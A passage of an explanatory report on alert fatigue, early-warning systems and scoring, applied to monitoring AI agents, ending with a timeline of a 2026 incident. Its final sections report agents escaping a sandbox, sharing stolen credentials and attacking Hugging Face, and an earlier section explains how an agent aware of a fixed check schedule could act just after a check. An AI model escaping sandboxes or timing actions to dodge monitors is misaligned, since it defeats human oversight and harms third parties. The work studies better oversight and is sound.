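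RTInsights' *When the Monitoring AI Is Usually Right, Your Team Stops Watching* (2026) argues that better monitors can make employees more complacent. Leigh Coney, the consultant who wrote it, points out that nobody records a decision about a case that never raised an alert, so the loss may surface weeks later in another department. The article presents no data, but a hypothetical example shows how complacency could cancel an improvement. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of incidents and attentive employees catch half of the rest, for a total of 95%. If the company improves the monitor so that it catches 95% by itself, but employees stop looking, the total is still 95%.

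### Hospitals, weather warnings and air traffic control

Evidence from working alarm systems is mixed. *From Sensing to Sense-Making*, a paper on wearable sensors, cites hospitals as a cautionary example, because staff there may ignore, silence or work around frequent, unspecific alarms even when the alarms are technically correct. Loss of trust from false alarms doesn't fully explain this, since too many correct alarms leave a nurse as short of time as too many false ones.

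Research on severe weather, including tornadoes, comes closer to isolating distrust. Melvin and Nguyen (2025), in *AWARE*, cite studies that associate false alarms with less trust in later warnings and weaker protective action. If fewer people take shelter, more could be hurt or killed when a tornado arrives. But the association alone doesn't show that false alarms are the cause, because places with many false alarms may differ in other ways.

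Air traffic controllers seem to cope much better. Their software warns them when two aircraft may come too close together. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) analysed 495 of these alerts, of which 45% were false. Control centres with more false alerts had more alerts with no response, but the study found no evidence that controllers were ignoring true alerts or responding to them more slowly. A companion paper on nearly the same number of alerts, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), also found that centres with more false alerts did not have more cases of aircraft coming too close.

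The main reason may be that controllers have their own view of the traffic. They often redirected an aircraft before the alert came, so the alarm was only a backup. Wickens and colleagues found that when a conflict was harder to picture, controllers depended more on the alerting system but complied less with its alerts. A person reviewing an AI system's activity is usually in this harder position, because she has not been following the session and may first learn of it from the alert.

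The false-alert rate was also much lower than in the running example. It ranged from 28% to 58% across the five facilities, close to the limit of about half that Axelsson set for his security officer, so these results cannot show what happens when 99% of alerts are false. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) describes a West African system in which experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts (99%) over 11 months to be false. Controllers received only about one alert a day, too few to overload them, but they had almost no reason to believe a new alert.

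Estimates of the false-alert rate also depend on the method. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, put the rate at 62% for conflict alerts during flight between airports and 91% for warnings that an aircraft was too low. They based these estimates partly on whether controllers responded. They could therefore have counted a true alert as a nuisance if a controller wrongly ignored it, which would hide the effect that researchers were looking for.

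Laboratory results vary too. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that people ignored warning sounds whether or not the sounds were fairly reliable. It also cites driving-simulator studies in which drivers complied with warnings about equally often at different false-alarm rates. Like the controllers, a driver who can see the road needs the alarm less.

### Time pressure

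Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference in misses between searches with no time limit, limits of 8 to 12 seconds and limits under 6 seconds. They caution that the tasks with short limits may have been easier in other ways. In an earlier experiment by Wolfe's group, forcing people to wait before answering did not eliminate the low-prevalence effect.

Some errors come from haste. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains that people who almost always answer "nothing there" can develop a habit of giving that answer too quickly. Letting them correct their last answer helps in such cases. A review tool could allow this by waiting a few seconds after each dismissal before closing the alert.

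In these search tasks, all the evidence is already on the screen. Someone reviewing an AI agent's activity may have to request network logs, read hours of the agent's work or ask another team what it was doing, so time pressure can stop them from gathering the evidence at all. The slow responses in Dixon and colleagues' experiment suggest that false alarms also add to this pressure by making people double-check true alarms.

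*Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, a study from January 2026, describes the combination of rare dangers, urgency and stress as underexplored.

### People who approve AI agents' actions

The closest modern equivalent to an unreliable alarm may be the permission prompt, which asks a user to approve an agent's next action. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, shows these prompts before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of them. This figure doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts if 99% of the proposed actions were safe.

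According to the website Hyrax, people in a test by Anthropic caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. People caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Distrust, the rarity of dangerous commands and tiredness could each explain the decline. People who clicked through prompts quickly may also have been more likely to reach the fiftieth, which would lower the later catch rate.

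Anthropic used this comparison to explain why it was replacing most prompts with the classifier. Which monitor is better depends on how many safe commands each one blocked as well as on its recall. Anthropic says the new mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. It also reports that, according to Hyrax, users reject 39% of an agent's plans. People may therefore give one important decision much more attention than a long series of small ones.

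*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 reports, actions went through under automatic approval, which some users turn on so they don't have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain anything. The collection includes only cases where something went wrong, so it can't be used to estimate how often approval works.

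People can also check the wrong thing. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing coding agents. The participants ran tests and inspected the agents' output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied greatly. This is closer to over-trust than to a cry-wolf effect, because the participants were actively checking. A company that only counted its reviewers' checks would not notice the problem.

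These studies suggest that the older findings apply at least partly to AI agents, though the findings are probably a better guide to quick approvals than to long investigations. An airport screener knows what a gun looks like, but a person reviewing an AI agent may have to judge whether an unfamiliar series of actions was authorised. In the study of research sabotage described earlier, half the projects were sabotaged and auditors had 90 minutes each, yet they barely did better than chance. Rarity and haste can't explain that result, so adding more incidents to the queue would not have fixed it.

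Users and professional reviewers also have different incentives. Rejecting a prompt delays a user's own work, but it doesn't delay the work of an employee whose job is to check alerts. The low approval-test scores may therefore exaggerate how badly a dedicated team would do. However, unlike a gauge or an X-ray image, an AI agent may write a convincing explanation for what it did.

### Evidence for design remedies

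Graded alerts show how likely an alert is to be true, for example by marking it red or yellow. If the bell-curve monitor marked alerts above 3.72 as red, about 7% of red alerts would be true, compared with 0.2% of yellow ones. If reviewers matched their response rate to these probabilities, they would find a true alert about every two days instead of every 12. If the company told them to check every red alert, they could find about seven true alerts a day. But reviewers could become too relaxed about yellow alerts, which include nearly a fifth of the true ones.

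Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to give reviewers reasons for an alert or more information about an agent's actions. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which complacency was especially likely when a system didn't explain its behaviour. But *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and people using it found errors faster and felt more confident but were not meaningfully more accurate. If the extra confidence leads reviewers to stop checking sooner, an explanation could do harm. Showing what a command would change seems more promising, since it directly addresses the problem with the "setup.py" prompt.

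Grouping duplicate alerts mainly reduces overload. If 64% of alerts were redundant, as in the FireEye survey, merging them would cut the running example's 1,009 alerts to about 360. But if true and false alerts were equally repetitive, precision would stay at 0.9%, so people would have no more reason to trust an alert. Grouping can also hide an escalation. Melvin and Nguyen propose a rule for emergency warnings that suppresses repeated messages about the same event within a set time. As written, it would also suppress an upgrade to the most extreme level within that time. They switched off these notifications in their simulations, so the simulations did not test the rule.

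Planted test alerts have stronger experimental support. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the ordinary trials. Mixing 50 extra trials that always contained a T into 250 ordinary ones raised the overall share with a T to 25%, and it increased the share of Ts that students found in the ordinary trials. After each extra trial, the screen showed students where the T was. To reach 25% in the running example, the company would need to plant about 320 alerts a day, which would add nearly a third to the reviewers' work. Planting about 100 a day would bring the share to 10%.

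The planted cases mainly helped students find targets that resembled them. When students searched for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra trials, with little sign of a benefit for a letter that never appeared in them. Eye tracking showed that students looked more at shapes resembling the letter planted most often. An AI company that planted only stolen-password incidents might therefore improve its detection of stolen passwords without improving its detection of anything else.

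Other studies are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies and that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, though they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did no better than having two people read each scan. Evidence on whether a second reader helps is mixed, and adding one doubles the reading work.

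Feedback on every ordinary alert would keep reminding reviewers that incidents are rare, which may make them require more evidence before reporting one, while feedback on planted incidents reminds them that incidents do occur. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, from October 2025, found that misleading people about their results can also reduce misses. A company could hardly mislead its own reviewers for long, and doing so would make their records unreliable.

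Another approach eliminated the effect in the laboratory. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people picked the item that most resembled a target instead of saying whether a target was present. Participants found rare targets as often as common ones. The effect returned when a later study also asked participants to decide whether the item they had picked was really a target. Reviewers could use such comparisons to rank alerts, but someone would still have to decide which alerts indicated dangerous activity.

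To counter over-trust in the monitor, Coney recommends that people who don't handle the live alerts regularly sample unflagged activity. He also suggests tracking how often staff verify the monitor's decisions and how often verification changes the outcome. The proposal is sensible, since a team under pressure to clear alerts has little time to look for activity the monitor missed, but Coney doesn't report a trial of it.

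The auditors would face an extreme case of the low-prevalence problem. In the running example, only about one unflagged session in a million is an incident, so an auditor could work for years without seeing one. She would be unlikely to stay alert unless the company also planted incidents in her sample. These would have to differ from the ones the monitor already catches, because the audit is meant to find incidents the monitor misses.

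## How early-warning systems are designed and scored under time pressure

Missile-warning officers, seismologists, health departments and nuclear inspectors have dealt with rare events, frequent false alarms and short deadlines for decades. Each group manages these problems differently, depending largely on how much it knows about how the harm develops. Some also score their systems by when an alert arrives, which recall and precision do not measure.

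### Missile warning

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from the Soviet Union to the United States, and one launched from a submarine can arrive much sooner. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes how the US system used that time. Infrared satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor shortly after launch, and ground radars detected the missile some minutes later. Because the satellites and radars measured different things, a fault or natural event that caused a false alert in one was unlikely to cause one in the other.

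The satellites had to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, so they also reacted to many harmless events. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine conferences about unusual readings or changes to the sensors and another 147 about possible threats to North America, or about seven conferences a day. Four cases led to a higher-level conference with senior commanders, and none led to the final one, which includes the president. No attack ever came, so nobody could measure the system's recall.

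The best-known false alarms of the period had quite different causes.

| Date | What the warning system reported | Cause | Evidence against an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 (US) | 1,400 missiles | Simulated attack data in the live system | Raw satellite data and radars |
| 3 June 1980 (US) | 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 | A faulty computer chip | Satellite and radar data, and inconsistent displays |
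| 26 September 1983 (Soviet Union) | 5 missiles | Probably sunlight reflected off clouds | The small number of missiles, and ground radar |

In 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack somehow got from a computer test into the regular warning display, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). A later summary by the Archive gives the number of missiles as 1,400, which would have been plausible for an all-out attack. NORAD, the US–Canadian command that assesses warnings, launched ten fighters, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. But officers checked the raw satellite data and the radars, and PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that neither showed any sign of an attack.

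The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says NORAD needed eight minutes to become confident that there was no attack. A declassified account from the National Security Archive, apparently about the same alert, says officers noticed anomalies within a minute and ruled out an attack in under six. Either would be fast enough for a missile that takes half an hour to arrive. But one 1960s radar system gave only three to seven minutes' warning of a launch from a submarine near the coast, so the check could have used up all the available time.

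A faulty chip in NORAD's communications equipment caused the alarm of June 1980. To test its lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos, and Strategic Air Command ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines.

Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts recognised the error within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and different command posts saw different numbers. The command posts could check reports of submarine launches because they received satellite and radar data directly as well as through NORAD. They had less to compare for land-based missiles because the radars tracking those missiles reported only to NORAD.

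Bayes' theorem shows why sensors that detect nothing are strong evidence against an attack. Suppose the satellites and the radars would each miss a mass attack 1% of the time, independently of each other. The chance that both showed nothing would be only 1 in 10,000 during an attack, but close to certain if there were no attack. Two sensors showing nothing therefore reduce the odds of an attack by a factor of about 10,000, whereas checking the faulty computer again would have given the officers almost no new information.

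Even so, the response continued after everyone had stopped believing the alert. An officer called a higher-level conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, which under standard procedure caused an airborne command post in the Pacific to prepare for takeoff. It took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat. Three days later, NORAD ran the same equipment to reproduce the fault. The fault recurred, and bomber crews started their engines again.

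NORAD then changed the format of its test messages, added a display of what it was sending to others, and built a separate test facility. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer that, under most conditions, he should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews. Hart and Goldwater defended the decision to start the engines as a prudent precaution that committed nobody to an attack. They worried more that officers already confused by stray data might fail to recognise a real attack.

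### The Soviet alarm of 1983

The Soviet Union had less time to check. Its radars could give about 15 minutes' warning, and it had just introduced satellites to extend this to about 30, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000). On 26 September 1983, the satellite system reported one US launch and then four more. The sun, the satellite and high clouds above a US missile field had probably lined up so that the clouds reflected sunlight towards the satellite.

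Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, decided the alarm was false because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that he distrusted the satellites and that the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual. But the radar could not have detected real missiles until minutes after the satellites did. Waiting for it would have used up most of the extra warning time the satellites were meant to provide.

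Petrov's reasoning would have been less useful in 1979, when the screens showed 1,400 missiles, and an enemy who knew his rule could have started an attack with only five. The Soviet Union apparently found a better solution the year after Petrov's false alarm, when it began using another satellite to watch the missile fields from a very different angle. Sunlight could not dazzle both satellites at once, so operators could check for a reflection without waiting for the radar. Forden and colleagues say it is unclear who had authority to order a launch in 1983, so nobody can be sure that Petrov's decision prevented a war.

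Sometimes a short wait is enough to settle whether a missile launch is a threat. In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched missiles in an exercise, and the area where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reports that the resulting conference ended after five minutes, once it was clear that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. A missile's path becomes easier to predict the longer it flies, so the officers knew they would soon have a clearer answer.

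### Earthquake warning

An earthquake-warning system detects an earthquake after it has started and tries to alert people before the strongest shaking reaches them. This is possible because the first waves, called P waves, travel at about 6 kilometres a second, while the more damaging S waves travel at about 3.5, and electronic alerts travel far faster than either. But a large earthquake takes time to reach its full size, so a system that waits to measure that size may warn people too late.

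Suppose a fault begins to break 100 kilometres from a city, and the earthquake reaches magnitude 6 after 5 seconds and magnitude 7 after 20. The S waves will take about 29 seconds to reach the city. After the earthquake reaches each magnitude, the system needs another 5 seconds to detect its size and send an alert.

| Alert when the earthquake reaches | Alert arrives after | Warning before the S waves |
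|---|---|---|
| Magnitude 6 | 10 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Magnitude 7 | 25 seconds | 4 seconds |

If a factory needs ten seconds to shut down a machine, only the lower threshold gives enough warning. But earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more are roughly ten times as common as those of magnitude 7 or more, a regularity seismologists call the Gutenberg–Richter law. If only those of magnitude 7 or more would damage the machine, about 90% of the early alerts will be false alarms. The factory should still use them if a damaged machine costs much more than nine unnecessary shutdowns.

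Real systems make similar compromises. ShakeAlert, which covers the US West Coast, sends alerts through the MyShake phone app for earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more to people who can expect at least weak shaking, which is far below the level that damages buildings. *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (Minson et al., 2019) found that low thresholds work best for users who can tolerate false alarms. Shaking varies so much between places that a system with a high threshold would often miss damaging shaking, even with the earthquake's exact size and location.

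An early-warning system may have to issue a warning while the event is still unfolding. In 2011, the Japan Meteorological Agency issued a public warning 8.6 seconds after it first detected the Tohoku earthquake, when it estimated the magnitude at 7.2. The final magnitude was 9.0. *Outline of the 2011 off the Pacific coast of Tohoku Earthquake* (Hoshiba et al., 2011) reports that the warning came more than 15 seconds before strong shaking throughout the Tohoku region. But the agency underestimated the shaking around Tokyo, because much of the fault had not yet broken.

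An AI company faces a similar choice when an agent does something mildly suspicious that occasionally leads to a serious incident. As with pauses, an early alert makes the most sense when the response imposes little burden and false warnings are not so frequent that people ignore them.

### Disease surveillance

Health departments use monitoring systems to look for outbreaks in data such as daily hospital visits. Real outbreaks are too rare to test these systems well, and investigators often can't say exactly when one began. Researchers therefore take several years of real data and add the patients that a simulated outbreak would produce. They know the day the simulated outbreak starts, so they can measure how long a system takes to detect it.

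To compare monitors fairly, researchers first adjust each one to raise the same number of false alerts on the original data. Otherwise, a monitor could look fast just because it raised alerts constantly.

Suppose a hospital averages 100 visits a day for coughs and fevers, with a standard deviation of 10. An outbreak adds 5 visits on its first day, 10 on the second, 20 on the third and 40 on the fourth.

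| False alerts on normal days | Visits needed for an alert | Day of alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 days | 116 | Day 3 |
| 1 in 100 days | 123 | Day 4 |
| 1 in 1,000 days | 131 | Day 4 |

This table ignores chance variation in daily visits. Reducing false alerts from one in 20 days to one in 100 delays the outbreak alert by a day, but reducing them further to one in 1,000 adds no delay because the outbreak is growing so fast. If the hospital can accept an alert on day 4, it might as well choose the highest threshold.

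An activity monitoring operating characteristic (AMOC) curve plots the detection delay against the rate of false alerts for every possible threshold. Tom Fawcett and Foster Provost proposed this kind of curve in 1999 for problems such as detecting phone fraud. It resembles a ROC curve, but has delay on the vertical axis instead of recall, so a lower curve is better. Researchers also have to decide how to count outbreaks that the monitor never detects, because leaving them out would reward a monitor that caught only the easy cases. One solution is to count the delay as the full length of the outbreak.

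Reis, Pagano and Mandl (2003), in *Using temporal context to improve biosurveillance*, added simulated outbreaks of different shapes, sizes and lengths to ten years of data on daily visits to a large teaching hospital. Monitors that combined several days of data detected more outbreaks, and detected them sooner, than monitors that used each day's data alone, while false alarms remained rare. This fits the theory behind CUSUM, which also adds up evidence over time.

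The real data matter because they include weekends, holidays and flu seasons, which artificial data might leave out. An AI company could run a similar test by inserting recorded incidents at random points in its harmless traffic, fixing the number of false alerts per day and measuring how long detection takes. The measured delay would apply only to incidents like the inserted ones.

A monitor that performs well in such a test can still produce more alerts than reviewers can handle. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes how Delphi, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University, tried raising an alert whenever a figure deviated too far from its recent average. The system produced tens of thousands of alerts a day. Reviewers gave up on it and searched the data by hand, guided partly by the news, and missed important events in smaller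 regions. When there were few interesting alerts, they also couldn't tell whether the day was calm or the threshold was wrong.

Delphi replaced the threshold with a ranking of up to five million data points a day, from most to least surprising. Joshi and colleagues report that reviewers became 54 times faster at finding important events, which include data errors. However, reviewers had already abandoned the earlier automatic alerts and were browsing the data manually, so much of the gain may come from having any usable automation. The figure also does not show how much earlier reviewers learned of outbreaks.

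### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. For each type of material, it estimates the conversion time, which is how long a country would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a nuclear explosive. It uses this estimate to set a timeliness goal for detecting the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium.

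The conversion times and goals in the following table come from the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary*. The last column is calculated from them, assuming that inspections are as far apart as the goal allows, that a country takes the material at a random time, and that an inspection has a 90% chance of discovering the loss.

| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal | Chance of detection before conversion |
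|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month | 21–30% |
| The same materials in pure, unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month | 21–63% |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months | 30–90% |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year | 23–90% |

For example, a monthly inspection has about a one in three chance of falling within a ten-day conversion period for metal. Multiplying that by 90% gives 30%. The deadline is shortest for the most dangerous material, but it is still longer than the conversion time. Inspectors have a little longer than the conversion time, because it leaves out moving the material and assembling the weapon. Seals and cameras can also reveal a theft, although inspectors may not see the evidence until their next visit.

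The IAEA's sampling plans commonly use a detection probability of 90% when inspectors need a high one and 20% when a low one is enough. Even a low probability may deter a government that has a lot to lose if it is caught. The agency also usually limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% or less in each statistical test, because inspectors have to investigate every apparent loss. If it ran 200 such tests and no nuclear material had been diverted, it could still expect up to ten false alarms.

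A country that knows the inspection schedule can take metal when it is least likely to be caught. If inspections are monthly and conversion takes ten days, the chance of detection before conversion is 30% if the country takes the metal on a random day, but zero if it does so the day after an inspection. If inspectors instead arrive at random, once a month on average, with a 90% chance of discovering the loss each time, the chance of detection within ten days is 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 26%, whenever the country begins. The IAEA uses unannounced and short-notice inspections partly for this reason.

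### Scores with and without a clock

Weather forecasters judge their warnings with three scores that count hits, misses and false alarms:

- Probability of detection = hits / (hits + misses). This is the same as recall.
- False-alarm ratio = false alarms / (hits + false alarms). This is 1 − precision, the share of alerts that are false.
- Critical success index = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms).

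In the running example, the false-alarm ratio is 99.1%, although the false-positive rate is only 0.1%. Unlike accuracy, the critical success index leaves out the harmless sessions that the monitor correctly ignored, so a monitor that never raises an alert scores zero. The monitor in the running example scores 9 / 1,010, or 0.9%.

These scores count an alert as a hit if it arrives by the deadline the forecaster has chosen, so an unsuitable deadline can give the wrong monitor the higher score. Suppose two monitors watch the same ten days of the running example's traffic, which include 100 incidents, and each monitor raises 10,000 false alerts. Every incident does its harm after 60 minutes. Monitor A flags 40 incidents after 10 minutes and another 55 after 45 minutes. Monitor B flags 70 after 15 minutes and another 10 after 45 minutes.

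| Score | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of detection | 95% | 80% |
| False-alarm ratio | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Critical success index | 0.94% | 0.79% |
| Average delay, counting each miss as 60 minutes | 32 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Incidents stopped if checking and responding take 30 minutes | 40 | 70 |
| Incidents stopped if checking and responding take 10 minutes | 95 | 80 |

Monitor A is better on all three forecasting scores. But if the company needs 30 minutes to check an alert and respond, it stops 30 more incidents with Monitor B, because most of Monitor A's alerts come too late. If the company needs only 10 minutes, it stops more with Monitor A. Monitor B would look better on an AMOC curve in both cases because its average delay is shorter. The most useful score is therefore the share of incidents flagged early enough for the company to stop them, at a number of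 false alerts the company can handle.

### PaSBench-Video

*PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of scoring to AI models that watch videos for signs of an accident. The benchmark has 481 videos that lead to an accident and 259 safe ones. The videos include dashboard camera footage, home and street surveillance, and computer-generated scenes of hospitals and factories. In each accident video, people marked the earliest frame that justified a warning and the frame in which the accident began. In one, an infant starts to climb the rail of a crib about eight seconds before falling.

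The researchers showed 13 models a three-second window of video, moved it forward 0.3 seconds at a time, and asked at each step whether to give a warning. The models also received their own notes on earlier scenes, but never saw later frames. A model's first warning counted as too early if it came before the danger was visible, and as valid if it came after that but at least one second before the accident. Otherwise, the model had warned too late or missed the accident.

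Results for two of the models show how much the score depends on the definition of success:

| What counts as success | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Any warning at least one second before the accident | 93.6% | 80.2% |
| The first warning is valid | 30.8% | 28.1% |
| The first warning is valid and identifies the right danger | 20.0% | 14.3% |

No model scored above 20.0% on the strictest test. Models that gave more warnings missed fewer accidents, but most of the extra first warnings were too early. Across the 13 models, 9% to 31% of first warnings were valid.

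Driving was especially difficult. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 38.9 false warnings per safe driving video. These videos lasted 36 seconds on average, so it warned at about a third of its checks. On dashboard videos from one of the two driving datasets, only 6.2% of its first warnings were valid, and it gave a false warning in 81.9% of the safe videos. On home and street surveillance, 56.2% of its first warnings were valid, and it gave a false warning in 22.7% of the safe videos. Zhao and colleagues suggest that ordinary traffic looks much like the moments before a crash, while a fall or a fire at home stands out.

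Even a 22.7% false-alarm rate would be far too high for a camera that rarely records an accident. If one home video in 1,000 showed a real danger, and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, only about 0.25% of the videos that triggered a warning would show a real danger.

Valid warnings, meaning first warnings that came between the start of the danger and the accident, had a median lead time of only 1.7 seconds, and 35% came less than a second before the accident. The test did not count the models' response time. The fastest model took a median of 3.5 seconds for each check, while the median time between the first visible danger and the accident was 3.0 seconds. In live use, even a model that recognised every danger from its first visible sign would usually have warned people too late.

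Some of the criticism of the models may be too harsh. When the start of a danger was unclear, annotators chose a later frame, so some reasonable warnings may have counted as too early. A driver might also welcome an early warning if there were few false ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that detection and false alarms are closely linked, but the correlation across models was 0.64, so some models may handle the trade-off better than others. They have stronger evidence that a high detection rate can hide badly timed warnings.

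Researchers could score monitors for AI agents in the same way. They would mark the first action that justified an alert and the last moment when someone could prevent the harm, then run the monitor at its normal speed. An alert before the first mark would count as a false alarm, even if the agent later did something wrong. Reviewers might disagree about where the first mark belongs in a long run of slightly suspicious actions, as annotators did with some videos.

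### What carries over to AI monitoring

Independent sensors are probably the easiest idea to copy, and OpenAI's layered system already uses network logs this way. As with the missile sensors, logs that show no connection are strong evidence against one only if they would almost certainly have recorded it. Logs are less useful when the alert concerns an agent's intentions, or when the agent used a connection it was allowed to use.

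Companies also need to keep tests separate from real alerts, as NORAD learned in 1979. Planted incidents can improve reviewers' performance, but a reviewer who mistakes one for a real attack may start an emergency response. Dismissing a real incident as a test is even more dangerous. A reliable label on each planted incident, hidden from reviewers, would let someone outside the review team stop an unnecessary response.

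AI monitoring has no equivalent of the physics that makes missiles and earthquake waves predictable. An agent that has stolen a password may use it within a second or weeks later, and nobody can calculate the delay from its previous actions. The cloud takeover described earlier took three hours, but the next attacker may be faster.

However, a company can slow down its own agents, which is impossible with a missile. For example, it could hold every large outbound data transfer for two hours. In the running example, 22 reviewers take an average of 54 minutes to resolve an alert, including the wait, and under the same queueing model they would resolve about nine in ten within two hours. The hold would give them a known deadline that they could usually meet. It would also delay harmless transfers, and it would not help if the agent found another way to send the data.

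A company could use the IAEA's method to choose such delays, grouping its agents by how quickly they could do serious damage and checking the fastest group most often. An agent that can change administrator accounts might need a check before every change, while one that can only edit a draft might need one check a day. As the safeguards table shows, even an accurate check will often come too late if the interval between checks is longer than the time to harm.

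Unlike earthquakes, attackers and some AI agents may change their behaviour to avoid detection, so a delay measured with simulated incidents can be shorter than the real delay once the monitor is in use. Checking at random times makes the timing harder to exploit. If a monitor reads an agent's work every 30 minutes, an agent that knows the schedule can do something harmful just after a check and have almost half an hour before the next. If the checks come at random times, 30 minutes apart on average, there is about a 28% chance that one happens during a ten-minute harmful task, whenever the agent starts it.

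## How long the AI incidents of 2026 took to detect and confirm

Public reports on the AI incidents of 2026 contain enough dates to measure some delays. The useful dates are when an incident started, when somebody first saw a sign of it, when the company confirmed what had happened, when it stopped the activity, and when it told outsiders. Few incidents have public dates for all five. The July attack on Hugging Face is the best documented.

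### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can attack software. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on a sandbox to keep the agents off the internet. The agents escaped the sandbox and looked for the answers to their tasks on Hugging Face. OpenAI was not running monitors for misaligned behaviour on this evaluation.

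| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server first gives an agent confidential data |
| 11 July, 05:04 | Agents share Hugging Face credentials on their message board |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent first runs commands on a Hugging Face server |
| 13 July | The attack on Hugging Face ends |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
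| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its data is affected |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

OpenAI's alert came eight days and seven hours after the first leak from Hugging Face. This figure makes the monitoring look better than it was, because the alert was about what agents were doing inside OpenAI on 19 July, not about the attack. OpenAI's responders then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

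*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists OpenAI's first enquiry under 16 July instead of 17 July. Either way, the two companies had been in touch for at least three days before they realised they were investigating the same attack.

The starting date is also disputable. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, comes with a replay of about 17,600 logged actions. The replay begins on 9 July, when the agents were still working from a third party's sandbox. OpenAI's detection delay was ten days if counted from that date.

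Once the attack reached Hugging Face, the agents shared stolen credentials 26 minutes after the first leak. A company that learned of the attack at the moment of the leak would have had only that long to check the alert and prevent harm. If it had learned on 8 July that agents had reached the internet, it would have had three days.

### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several chances to learn this earlier. One of its teams noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet around 26 May, 46 days before the first leak from Hugging Face. On 27 June, 14 days before the leak, staff traced an alert to the message board. On 5 July, responders to an outage discovered that agents had taken over Artifactory, the internal software service.

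OpenAI acted quickly on the third warning and had rebuilt the service by early 6 July, but agents reached the internet again 47 hours later. Responders had fixed the weaknesses they knew about, but the agents still had the same goals and soon found other weaknesses.

OpenAI therefore detected this incident either eight days late or 46 days early, depending on which events count as part of it. If the May, June and July events were one incident, OpenAI detected it early but failed to contain it. If the attack on Hugging Face was a separate incident, the earlier events were near misses and OpenAI detected the attack late. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the question of when a single AI incident begins and ends as unsolved.

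The June decision looks worse in hindsight than it may have at the time. ExploitGym tasks require agents to attack software, so a harmless run and a dangerous one can both look like an attack. Staff who traced an alert to this evaluation already had an innocent explanation for it. OpenAI says the classifiers it uses for customers would have flagged the models' ExploitGym answers as unsafe. But they would presumably also have flagged agents that stayed in the sandbox, so a flag would have been weak evidence of an escape.

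### Five and a half hours on 19 July

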